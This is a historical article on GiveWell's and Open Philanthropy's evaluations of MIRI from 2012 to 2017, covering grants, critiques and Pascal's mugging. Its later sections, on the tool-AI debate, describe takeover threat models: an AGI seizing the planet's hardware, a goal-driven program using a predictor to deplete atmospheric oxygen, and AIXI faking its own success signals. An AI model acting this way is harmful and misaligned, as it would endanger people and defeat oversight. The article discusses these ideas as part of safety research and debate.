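# GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's evaluations of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012 to 2017

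## The organisations, and how each judged merit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. Between 2011 and 2017, its case for donors' money was considered several times, first by the charity evaluator GiveWell and then by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. GiveWell declined to recommend MIRI in 2012. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, although reviewers had found most of the work it submitted unimpressive. It gave MIRI another $3.75 million in 2017, largely because one researcher had written a very favourable review.

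GiveWell and Open Philanthropy both published their reasons at length. Open Philanthropy explained in 2016 that it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and that it expected other donors to want a frank opinion. MIRI had few of the signs outsiders usually use to tell good research from bad, so donors could use a funder's opinion instead. The published documents let readers check how far that opinion rested on what the reviewers had written.

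### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The "singularity" is the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence. MIRI says its founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of such machines. Within three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that getting one to share human values would be a separate problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to that problem. The institute called its goal Friendly AI, meaning a very capable AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want.

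The institute had an audience and some wealthy supporters instead of university posts and journal articles. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and in February 2009 used them to start LessWrong, a community blog where many of the institute's later visitors and recruits first learned of the institute. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which opened at Stanford University and drew well-known speakers. The magazine The New Atlantis reported that Yudkowsky shared a panel with the investor Peter Thiel at the 2009 meeting, and that Michael Vassar of the institute moderated.

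Thiel was also the main donor. He matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the staff for GiveWell, they said the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. Timelines records that the institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, a large sum for an organisation of its size.

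The academic record was thin, but Yudkowsky had written chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, also cited him and mentioned Friendly AI. Staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they were trying to publish more, partly to raise their prestige.

The institute changed course soon afterwards. It sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, took its present name on 30 January 2013, and announced that April that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. The shift mattered to evaluators because a mathematician can check a theorem more easily than anyone can judge whether an essay on the fate of humanity is right.

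### What GiveWell required

Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded GiveWell in 2007. According to Open Philanthropy, they had been trying to donate as effectively as possible and wanted to help people in the same position, who had little time and were looking for charities backed by strong evidence. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) required four things of a top charity: strong evidence that its work improves lives, a low cost for the good done, room for more funding, and openness with donors. GiveWell meant its top-charity recommendations for casual donors without expertise.

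GiveWell required rigorous evidence that lives had improved. It explained in *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2013) that it had found such evidence in academic studies, for example of insecticide-treated nets against malaria, but never in charities' evaluations of themselves. It also estimated figures such as the cost per life saved, though it advised readers not to take them literally, and it always visited a charity's work in the field at least once.

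"Room for more funding", the least obvious of the requirements, means that an extra dollar would let the charity do more of what it does well. An excellent charity may have none, and GiveWell more than once withdrew a recommendation because the charity had already raised as much as it could use.

Few organisations passed GiveWell's review. It went through 59 applications in its first year and the websites of over 300 charities in 2009. Karnofsky (2012) reported in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* that by July 2012 GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more like them soon.

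The Singularity Institute could not have met this standard however good its work was. Nobody can run a trial on the arrival of superhuman AI, and if the institute succeeded, a catastrophe would simply not happen. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. When a reader commented that Friendly AI did not suit GiveWell's standard method, Karnofsky agreed.

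In the same comment thread, one reader suggested that if human extinction is bad enough, even a small reduction in its likelihood outweighs anything a conventional charity can do. This argument would matter for years. Karnofsky accepted the claim taken literally, but denied that it favoured any particular charity. He complained that most such arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the proposal or the people being considered. He thought projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term were more likely to succeed because they could be corrected against real results.

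Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who would later lead Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, objected to Karnofsky that low odds alone are no reason to refuse, since a single vote also has tiny odds of deciding an election and voting can still be reasonable. Karnofsky replied that he would gladly pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he had no sense of the numbers at all. Beckstead answered that one can be confident a probability lies above some floor without knowing what it is. Nobody knows whether the copper market will be booming in thirty years, he argued, but the odds are surely better than one in a thousand.

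That answer works better for the risk from AI than for MIRI. A donor can believe that AI has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and still have no lower bound on the chance that a gift to MIRI would prevent it. To estimate the second chance, the donor must judge MIRI's people and their work, and GiveWell's method offered no way to do that.

### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

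Meanwhile, GiveWell was finding its own standard too narrow. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, published on 8 September 2011, Karnofsky (2011) described a new arm of GiveWell that would consider any giving opportunity in any field. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on it, and donors had committed at least $1 million in advance.

*GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) set out looser criteria for Labs a month later. A project should have either a chance of going extremely well or a high likelihood of doing respectable good. It should also have room for more funding, and either clear deliverables, so that failure would be visible, or people in whom GiveWell had confidence. Under these rules a speculative research group with no measurable results could in principle qualify based on its potential and its people, although confidence in people is far harder to document than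 the effect of a malaria net.

Most of the money came from a couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and worked with GiveWell from early on, and Tuna joined GiveWell's board. On 20 August 2014, GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed their joint project, GiveWell Labs, the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) added in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the new name was so far only a brand, and that everyone who worked under it was formally on the staff of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

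The Open Philanthropy Project became a separate company on 1 June 2017. One reason, Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, was that its work was more debatable than GiveWell's and might harm GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. Their audiences also differed, since GiveWell advised many small donors and Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich ones. Open Philanthropy dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *Our History*).

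The 2012 refusal came from GiveWell, the 2016 grant from Open Philanthropy while it was still a project inside GiveWell, and the 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy as an independent company. Karnofsky led or co-led the organisation each time. Formally, Open Philanthropy recommended the grants and Good Ventures made them, but in practice Open Philanthropy's staff decided.

### Referees, funders and credentials

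Peer review is the main reason people trust research they have not checked themselves. A scientist normally submits a paper to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. An editor or committee picks a few referees who work on related problems and usually stay anonymous to the author. The referees check the argument as far as their time allows, compare it with what is already known, and report whether it is sound, new and interesting enough to publish. The editor or committee then decides whether to accept it.

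A good referee can tell whether a proof follows from its assumptions and whether somebody else published the theorem ten years ago, but is badly placed to judge whether those assumptions will fit any machine that anyone builds, or whether the next paper will be better. Referees also disagree, even within an established field, about what counts as interesting. Where no established field exists, an editor may struggle to find suitable referees. MIRI was roughly in this position. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI's work did not always fall within an academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to evaluate it. MIRI could still use ordinary peer review when a paper fit an existing field. One of the five pieces of work it submitted for review in 2016 had already appeared in the proceedings of a conference on computer-assisted theorem proving.

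A funding officer, unlike a referee, asks what will happen if the group gets the money and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A referee's report helps answer these questions but cannot settle them. A funder may sensibly support people whose papers disappoint, because it expects better ones or values something else they do, and may turn away first-rate researchers who already have plenty of money.

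Open Philanthropy's process in 2016 followed this division fairly closely. It commissioned eight academics as external reviewers to help judge how much progress MIRI had made. Its technical advisers, four AI researchers whom it already consulted, considered both this progress and whether the research would reduce the danger from AI. Staff then weighed both groups' views against factors that no reviewer of a paper would consider, such as MIRI's early part in drawing attention to the problem.

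Funders have more freedom and face less correction than journal editors, who will lose their readers if they print false theorems. A foundation with a poor strategy may carry on for decades. Karnofsky made this point in 2012 when he said that money given to nonprofits is "ultimately not accountable to anyone or anything", so a funder suffers only the consequences it imposes on itself. Publishing its reasoning was one way for Open Philanthropy to hold itself accountable.

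A credential, such as a degree or acceptance by a journal, leads people who cannot judge a piece of work themselves to trust it. A grant from a respected funder can also be a credential, but it is harder to interpret. Acceptance by a journal means that some specialists thought a paper sound, while a grant means that somebody thought the money well spent, possibly for reasons unrelated to the soundness of any paper. Readers cannot tell from the amount alone which reasons counted.

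GiveWell designed its recommendations as credentials that casual donors could rely on. Karnofsky also wanted credentials for his own use. He knew little about AI research, so in 2011 he asked the Singularity Institute for outward signs of ability such as publications and patents. By 2016 his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, knew that its grants could serve as credentials too. It chose to give $500,000 because that amount would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", and later wrote that it had held back from a larger grant partly because that might have signalled too strong an endorsement.

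### The people

MIRI and its evaluators were connected from the start. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. GiveWell also had close ties to the movement. One of the six people below moved between the evaluators and MIRI.

- Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, wrote its 2012 judgement of the Singularity Institute, and was executive director of Open Philanthropy when it made the 2016 grant.
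- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and set out most of the ideas for which it became known.
- Luke Muehlhauser came to the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November; as Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, announced, he left for a research post at GiveWell on 1 June 2015.
- Nate Soares, a former Google employee, succeeded him, having written a dozen papers in about a year as a MIRI researcher, by the count of Soares (2015), in *Introductions*.
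- Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy's program officer for scientific research, was the primary investigator for the 2016 grant.
- Daniel Dewey, its program officer for risks from advanced AI, studied MIRI's research programme for the same decision.

### The decisions and the sums

The grants below total about $14.6 million. All were for general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $150,000 for a MIRI programme to retrain people for work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems.

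- June 2010: Karnofsky writes on GiveWell's blog that the Singularity Institute is not a strong opportunity for donors.
- February 2011: Karnofsky interviews the institute's staff. No recommendation follows.
- May 2012: Karnofsky explains on LessWrong why GiveWell does not plan to recommend the institute.
- August 2016: $500,000, the award that appears in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). Open Philanthropy decides against a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years.
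- October 2017: $3,750,000 over three years, or $1.25 million a year, the largest contribution to that date according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).
- February 2019: $2,652,500 over two years, a figure from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that includes money added that November.
- February 2020: $7,703,750 over two years. Good Ventures provides $6,243,750 of it, and the remaining $1.46 million, as MIRI (2020) explained, comes through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

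## 2011 and 2012: GiveWell declines to recommend the Singularity Institute

### The February 2011 interview

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, and in February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed some of its staff, including Jasen Murray, who ran its visiting fellows programme. Murray and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, later corrected Karnofsky's notes in a few places.

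The institute had four full-time salaried employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows, who mostly worked for room and board, cost another $15,000 a month. Thiel's $250,000 would have covered half of the institute's yearly expenses.

The staff worked on a mix of projects. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality, while Salamon and Carl Shulman tried to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. The fellows worked on theories of Friendly AI and on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that some people are better than others at making sense of things.

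Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute whether much more money would let it do much more. It told him it had no immediate plans for such money, though a team that could build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. He took this to mean that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He then considered, in stockbrokers' terms, whether the institute was a "hold", which existing donors should keep supporting and others should leave alone, or a "sell", which nobody should support.

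He already agreed with the institute that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity. His intuition was that its work would not help, but he knew so little about AI that he gave this little weight and looked at how better-informed people responded to the institute. The famous ones mostly ignored it, and the acquaintances he thought best placed to judge its arguments rejected them for much the same reasons he did.

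He therefore asked for evidence he could judge, in the form of patents, publications, commercially viable products or endorsements from impressive people. He considered an achievement impressive if many people had tried it and few had succeeded. He did not think making AI safe required a patent, but the case for the institute depended on its people having rare insight. He thought people with such insight should be able to use some of it to achieve a success that outsiders would recognise. Trying to do so would also hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

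The staff accepted most of this. They mentioned Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the staff's ideas without finding one. They blamed their thin record partly on changes of direction, such as Yudkowsky's decision to abandon a programming language called Flare after he concluded that it solved the wrong problem.

They were less sure about patents and products. Publishing useful knowledge about building AI might help somebody else build an unfriendly one first, which would work against their mission. Karnofsky replied that they could choose something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. (Translation turned out to be a poor example, since the neural network design behind today's most capable AI systems came out of research on machine translation.) The institute's fear was consistent with its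 beliefs, but a group with no useful ideas could give the same reason for never having published any, so an outsider could learn nothing from that explanation.

The interview ended without a verdict. When a reader of GiveWell's blog asked again in January 2012, Karnofsky had not changed his mind. He wrote that the institute's representatives had since told him they could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

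### The complaints of May 2012

The launch of GiveWell Labs brought the institute within GiveWell's scope. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. He posted the essay only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. The people who commented on his draft included Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who both helped Open Philanthropy evaluate MIRI in 2016.

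Much of the essay concerns the institute's ideas about AI, which Karnofsky thought would make a catastrophe more likely if anyone acted on them. The rest is about the institute as an organisation. GiveWell had usually been able to avoid personal judgements, because it could recommend a charity for repeating what had worked before. The institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky felt he had to say what he thought of its people.

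He began with the quality of the institute's arguments. He had read a very large share of what it had published without finding a clear answer to his objections about AI. Since one of its main aims was to convince people that AI was dangerous, he took this as evidence against its general competence.

Karnofsky also found few impressive endorsements of the institute. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement by either man supporting the institute's specific views. He gathered from their talks at the Singularity Summit that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might support the institute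 because they liked the Summit, and he would not treat a donation as a credential unless he knew what the donor believed.

Karnofsky also criticized the institute for resisting feedback loops, by which he meant ways to learn from the world whether one is doing well. He wanted charities to set themselves hard tests because they have no customers to lose, though he relaxed this demand in later years. He thought the institute had passed up its chances to test itself. He considered its new strategic plan an improvement, but found its goals either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

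Karnofsky was harshest about the institute's view of its own rationality. Its people often wrote as if they reasoned better than almost everyone else, and they were setting up a separate group to train others. He had read most of Yudkowsky's blog posts on rationality, known as the Sequences, and had enjoyed and largely agreed with them. But he argued that someone can write enjoyable and accurate essays on what makes a good basketball player without being able to play, and that a successful company, a prestigious prize or a fortune would be better evidence of superior rationality. He suspected that overconfidence was already doing harm, by leading the institute to blame its critics' reasoning when it failed to persuade them and to hire people who shared its preconceptions.

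Its activities also seemed unconnected to its goals. It wanted to develop a theory of Friendly AI, but its staff published little per person and appeared to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books.

Finally, the theft of $118,803 had cost the institute 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky saw this as a major failure of hiring or financial controls and had found no satisfactory public explanation. He dated the theft to 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, put it in 2010 in a list posted under the essay, but wrote 2009 in a later reply. 2009 is probably right, because a prospective donor who went through the institute's tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* found that it had reported the loss for that year.

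That donor knew about the theft, thought the institute used its money efficiently and decided to give. Theft from charities is also fairly common. KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud* names nearly fifty in the San Francisco area that had reported misappropriated funds, including a hospital and the city's ballet. Still, losing a fifth of a year's budget would be serious for most organisations.

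Karnofsky also admired how sincerely the institute's people wanted to help the world and how much they cared about being right, and he expected some improvement under Muehlhauser. But he warned donors against picturing the institute as an early version of some famous success, because people rarely hear of the organisations that fail.

The complaints about endorsements, feedback and rationality overlap because all three are based on the institute's lack of achievements that outsiders could recognise, which Karnofsky had already raised in 2011. The theft and the scattered activities are separate evidence, but they mainly concern how well the institute was run.

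### Pascal's mugging

Many supporters told Karnofsky that even if the arguments were weak and the staff mediocre, the goal was so important that a tiny probability of success would justify a donation. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky himself coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill a vast number of people. Suppose you choose by expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion and he threatens ten trillion people, paying him saves ten lives on average, so you should pay. If you lower the chance to one in a quadrillion, he can threaten ten quadrillion people, and paying him still saves ten lives on average.

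Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor do not lower a threat's probability as fast as the number of victims rises, even though a bigger threat seems harder to believe. They make a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it, and a very short program can describe an enormous number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The extra arrow hardly lengthens the program, so it hardly lowers the probability, but it makes the number of victims too large to write out. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in which Pascal hands his wallet to a mugger who assures him that nothing infinite is involved.

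A charity's chance of success may be far higher than the chance that the mugger in Pascal's Mugging is telling the truth. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a later essay on the puzzle, criticizes people who apply the name to any argument that combines low odds with high stakes. Karnofsky used it more narrowly, for the situation he had described to Beckstead in 2010, in which he had no sense of the probability at all.

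Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people. The second option saves eight lives on average, but only 0.08 of a life if the true chance is one in a hundred billion. A donor who cannot tell which figure is right cannot use the calculation to choose between the options. Beckstead's point about floors did not persuade Karnofsky, who answered on GiveWell's blog that he could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold. He allowed that someone confident that it exceeded 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

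He had also argued in earlier posts, on statistical grounds, that a donor should combine any rough estimate of a charity's value with a prior, and should give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. The prior is what one would expect of a charity before looking at this one. Suppose charities typically do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates 1,000 units for a particular charity, with a standard error of 1,000. If both follow the bell curve, the combined estimate is about 1.001, barely above the prior, because the 1,000-unit estimate is so uncertain. This result depends heavily on the bell curve, though. A donor who thinks a few charities do thousands of times more good than the rest will get a much higher number, and the adjustment does not resolve the strict version of the mugging.

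The institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they did not use the argument from tiny chances, though others might use it on their behalf, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the probability of a large impact was "not tiny". So both sides agreed that the institute had to be good at its work to deserve money, but they disagreed about whether it was.

### Advice to donors, and an offer

Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute, and thought that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than giving, because the institute would have a reason to improve. He still accepted that it should have some funding. He suggested that donors who wanted to prevent human extinction could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds a gift until the donor recommends where to send it. They could put "existential risk" in the fund's name, so that anyone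 starting a better organisation would know the money was there.

He also explained how the institute could change his mind. He said he could not promise to read every comment, but he would carefully consider up to 50,000 words that the institute's executive director or a majority of its board had approved for publication. A bad answer would lower his opinion of the institute, so it had reason to choose its words carefully.

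### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the essay and agreed with a good deal of it. He told Karnofsky that the objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered by the institute. In a comment under the essay he listed what had changed since September 2011:

- The institute had had no strategic plan, and now had one that its board had approved.
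- It had had a broken donor database or none, and now had a comprehensive one.
- It had ignored its accountant's recommendations, and was now working with the accountant to follow them.
- It had watched its money so loosely that thieves could take $118,000 before anyone noticed. Three or four people now checked the accounts regularly.
- It had published very few peer-reviewed papers, and expected more in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

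Muehlhauser said that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", and did not claim that this made it look great. When someone suggested that the improvements had needed more money, he disagreed, saying that most of them cost little and came from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. He blamed the delay on "a gap in general rationality". When he phoned the institute's advisers as its new director, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. As an intern in 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

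Yudkowsky answered that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had also failed. Donations had kept it open long enough to find Muehlhauser. This is a fair point against Karnofsky's advice, since an institute with less money might have closed before anyone could reform it. It is a little awkward, though, that Yudkowsky said he had read the beginner's guide in 2000.

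Muehlhauser published the full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), in July. He conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them, and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. The institute had won court judgments for the full amount against the two former employees who took the money, and had by then recovered several thousand dollars.

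He also argued that commercial products would generally distract the institute from its mission. It had spent its time building a community, he said, because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and suitable mathematicians, and it had only recently had much hope of getting either. On wealth and prizes, he said psychologists had found that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route to it. He quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that every critic had a different obvious solution to the problem of AI, and argued that the institute could therefore hardly have answered Karnofsky's in advance.

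Muehlhauser submitted three documents under the offer: the July reply, his list of changes, and a separate essay by Yudkowsky on AI. By his count, they totaled 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of what Karnofsky had promised to read.

Karnofsky thanked them both but did not change his recommendation. He noticed that several of their answers relied on describing the institute's mission more broadly. If it existed to reduce the danger from AI by whatever means seemed best, then community-building was not a distraction, and the institute could survive the failure of one theory. But he thought that the broader the mission, the more impressive the team had to be. Donors can compare a group that promises a particular theory with its rivals and check whether it produces the theory, but they have to trust a group that promises to do whatever will help. Karnofsky wanted exceptional people before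 he would give that trust. He had enjoyed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit, but did not think they were enough. Being better than other groups concerned with AI was not enough either, because he meant to compare the institute with every charity that asks for donations.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, seems to have identified the weakness in this argument. He asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would pass, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors withheld their money. Withholding money makes sense if it leads the institute to improve or if something better comes along, but otherwise it only delays the donations.

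### Whether outside achievement was a fair test

Karnofsky could not judge the institute's theories himself, so it was sensible to ask for outside achievement, such as a prize or a successful product, which is hard to fake. It was also possible for a group in this field to meet that request. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University led by Nick Bostrom, worked on many of the same questions, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that it had many peer-reviewed papers and that Bostrom had won some major awards. Its affiliation with Oxford helped it earn that recognition. But Karnofsky had told the Singularity Institute in 2011 that he doubted the relevance of publications in philosophy, so even Bostrom's record might not have satisfied him.

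But a lack of achievements is weaker evidence about a team than their presence would be. Suppose that one team in ten has the rare ability the institute needed, and that 60% of those teams, but only 5% of the others, would by now have an achievement outsiders admire. The chance that a team has the ability would then rise from 10% to 57% if it had such an achievement, and fall to about 4.5% if it didn't. These figures are made up, but the asymmetry exists whenever able people may have been doing work that earns no prizes. The institute's lack of achievements is therefore a better reason for Karnofsky not to recommend it than for him to advise existing donors to stop giving.

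The test can also miss good work that nobody wrote up. According to one participant in the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky had once argued informally that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, would choose to feed itself false signals of success if it could, and had convinced the researchers who devised AIXI. Other people published the first proofs, at a conference in 2011. If the story is accurate, the institute had an original idea that experts in the field accepted, but got no credential for it. The institute is partly at fault, since other researchers cannot easily build on an argument they have never seen.

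Poor bookkeeping is even weaker evidence of whether someone can do mathematics, and Yudkowsky protested that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. GiveWell would have needed specialists to judge his theoretical work directly, and in 2012 little of it was written in a form they were used to. Muehlhauser called a theory of decision-making the institute's major public technical breakthrough, but the institute had not yet written it up in the field's format and vocabulary and had only just hired a philosopher to do so.

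## 2012: the dispute over Friendly AI and tool AI

By May 2012 Karnofsky trusted his own opinion of the institute's technical arguments more than he had in 2011, after long talks with its supporters and other people he thought understood the subject. He set out three main objections in the essay where he also criticized the institute as an organisation. He did not think these objections made a tight case, partly because he found the institute's own arguments too vague to refute.

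### The institute's argument

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Karnofsky meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It also relies on the idea of a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world. Karnofsky's version has six steps:

1. Somebody may build an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and will act to get the highest score it can.
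3. It will be so much more intelligent than people that it can reshape the world to raise its score, and nobody will be able to stop it.
4. Its utility function therefore has to fit reasonably well with what people want. A "Friendly" AGI would improve the world, and an "Unfriendly" one would essentially wipe out humanity or do something worse.
5. The utility function will be Unfriendly unless its designers take great care, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible.
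6. Somebody therefore needs a theory of how to make a utility function Friendly before the first powerful AGI exists. They could use the theory to build the AGI themselves or give it to whoever does.

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make such a theory reliable enough, that an AGI has to maximise anything, and that AGI would arrive in a form the theory fits. He set aside more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI would come soon and whether an Unfriendly one would attack people when it could bargain with them. (He pointed out that people are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would often like to be rid of them, but have not managed it.) He would have thought the institute's case strong if these familiar doubts had been the only problems with it.

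### A theory nobody could test

Karnofsky thought that if the institute built an AGI and switched it on, the chance of a catastrophe would be more than 90%. He thought this would be true even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly and found nothing wrong.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this number, but he quoted Wei Dai's comparison to cryptographers, who even after decades of practice often prove that a scheme is secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or a gap in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought the danger from AGI was worse. Programmers might express their values perfectly in mathematics and find that those values lead to disaster. Or the utility function might be fine, but the AGI might have a wrong picture of the world that nobody would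 notice until the AGI had already changed a great deal. His main reason, which was also behind his complaint about feedback loops, was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published that June, Yudkowsky (2012) agreed that the problem was very hard and that most goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone. But he said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He wanted to prove that an AI that rewrites its own code would remain stable, because he thought disaster was certain without that proof. He expected most of the work to be choosing the right thing to prove. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, since the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He said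 he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky had not justified his 90%. But a finite problem can still be too hard for people to solve in time. Karnofsky's scenario allows neither two hundred years nor guesses that can safely be wrong, and such guesses would provide the feedback he said was missing. The two men mostly agreed about why the problem was hard, and neither had a good way to quantify its difficulty.

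### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky thought he knew of a safer way to build an AGI. He had worked it out with Jaan Tallinn in a phone call on 10 May 2011, which Dario Amodei joined, and in emails that continued until 24 June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

On the phone, Karnofsky suggested that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn answered that even the calculation might be dangerous, since a powerful enough machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check an answer. Karnofsky did not see why a machine would do that. Two days later, he wrote that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code, and that somebody who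 understood how people turn data into predictions could likewise program that method into faster hardware.

Tallinn said he had never considered this possibility, but a day later he objected that, however harmless the predictor was, anyone could connect it to a trivial "master program" with a goal of its own. The master program might repeatedly query the predictor for data to send over the internet that would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried that a person would use it to take over the world. He thought research on Friendliness would do little to stop such a person.

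Karnofsky compared his proposal to Google Maps and wrote out a short program for it. The program uses the user's request to work out how to score outcomes. It then predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the best score. Only the prediction step would require abilities that people and computers did not already have. Tallinn replied that this step was the one that worried him. Karnofsky saw it as just a formula that turns data into predictions, and could not see how calculating it would interfere with the world.

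Tallinn also argued that if several groups had such systems, competition would put pressure on each to keep its own from sitting idle, for example while it waited for a human to respond. Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but didn't think it very relevant, because he thought the first reckless person to switch on such a system would probably use it to develop superweapons and win before any rivals mattered.

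By the end of their discussion, Tallinn thought they had found the source of their disagreement. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a planner like Google Maps, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all this below 10% simply because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but was close enough for now. He later made a similar criticism of the institute, that it assumed too many things at once. The criticism applied only partly to his own position, because he thought it most likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before anybody built an AGI, in which case his argument would not depend on the first AGI being a planner.

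### Display or execute

In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky called his proposal "tool" AI and contrasted it with an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, based on their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it in a form the user can understand, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that would also score well.

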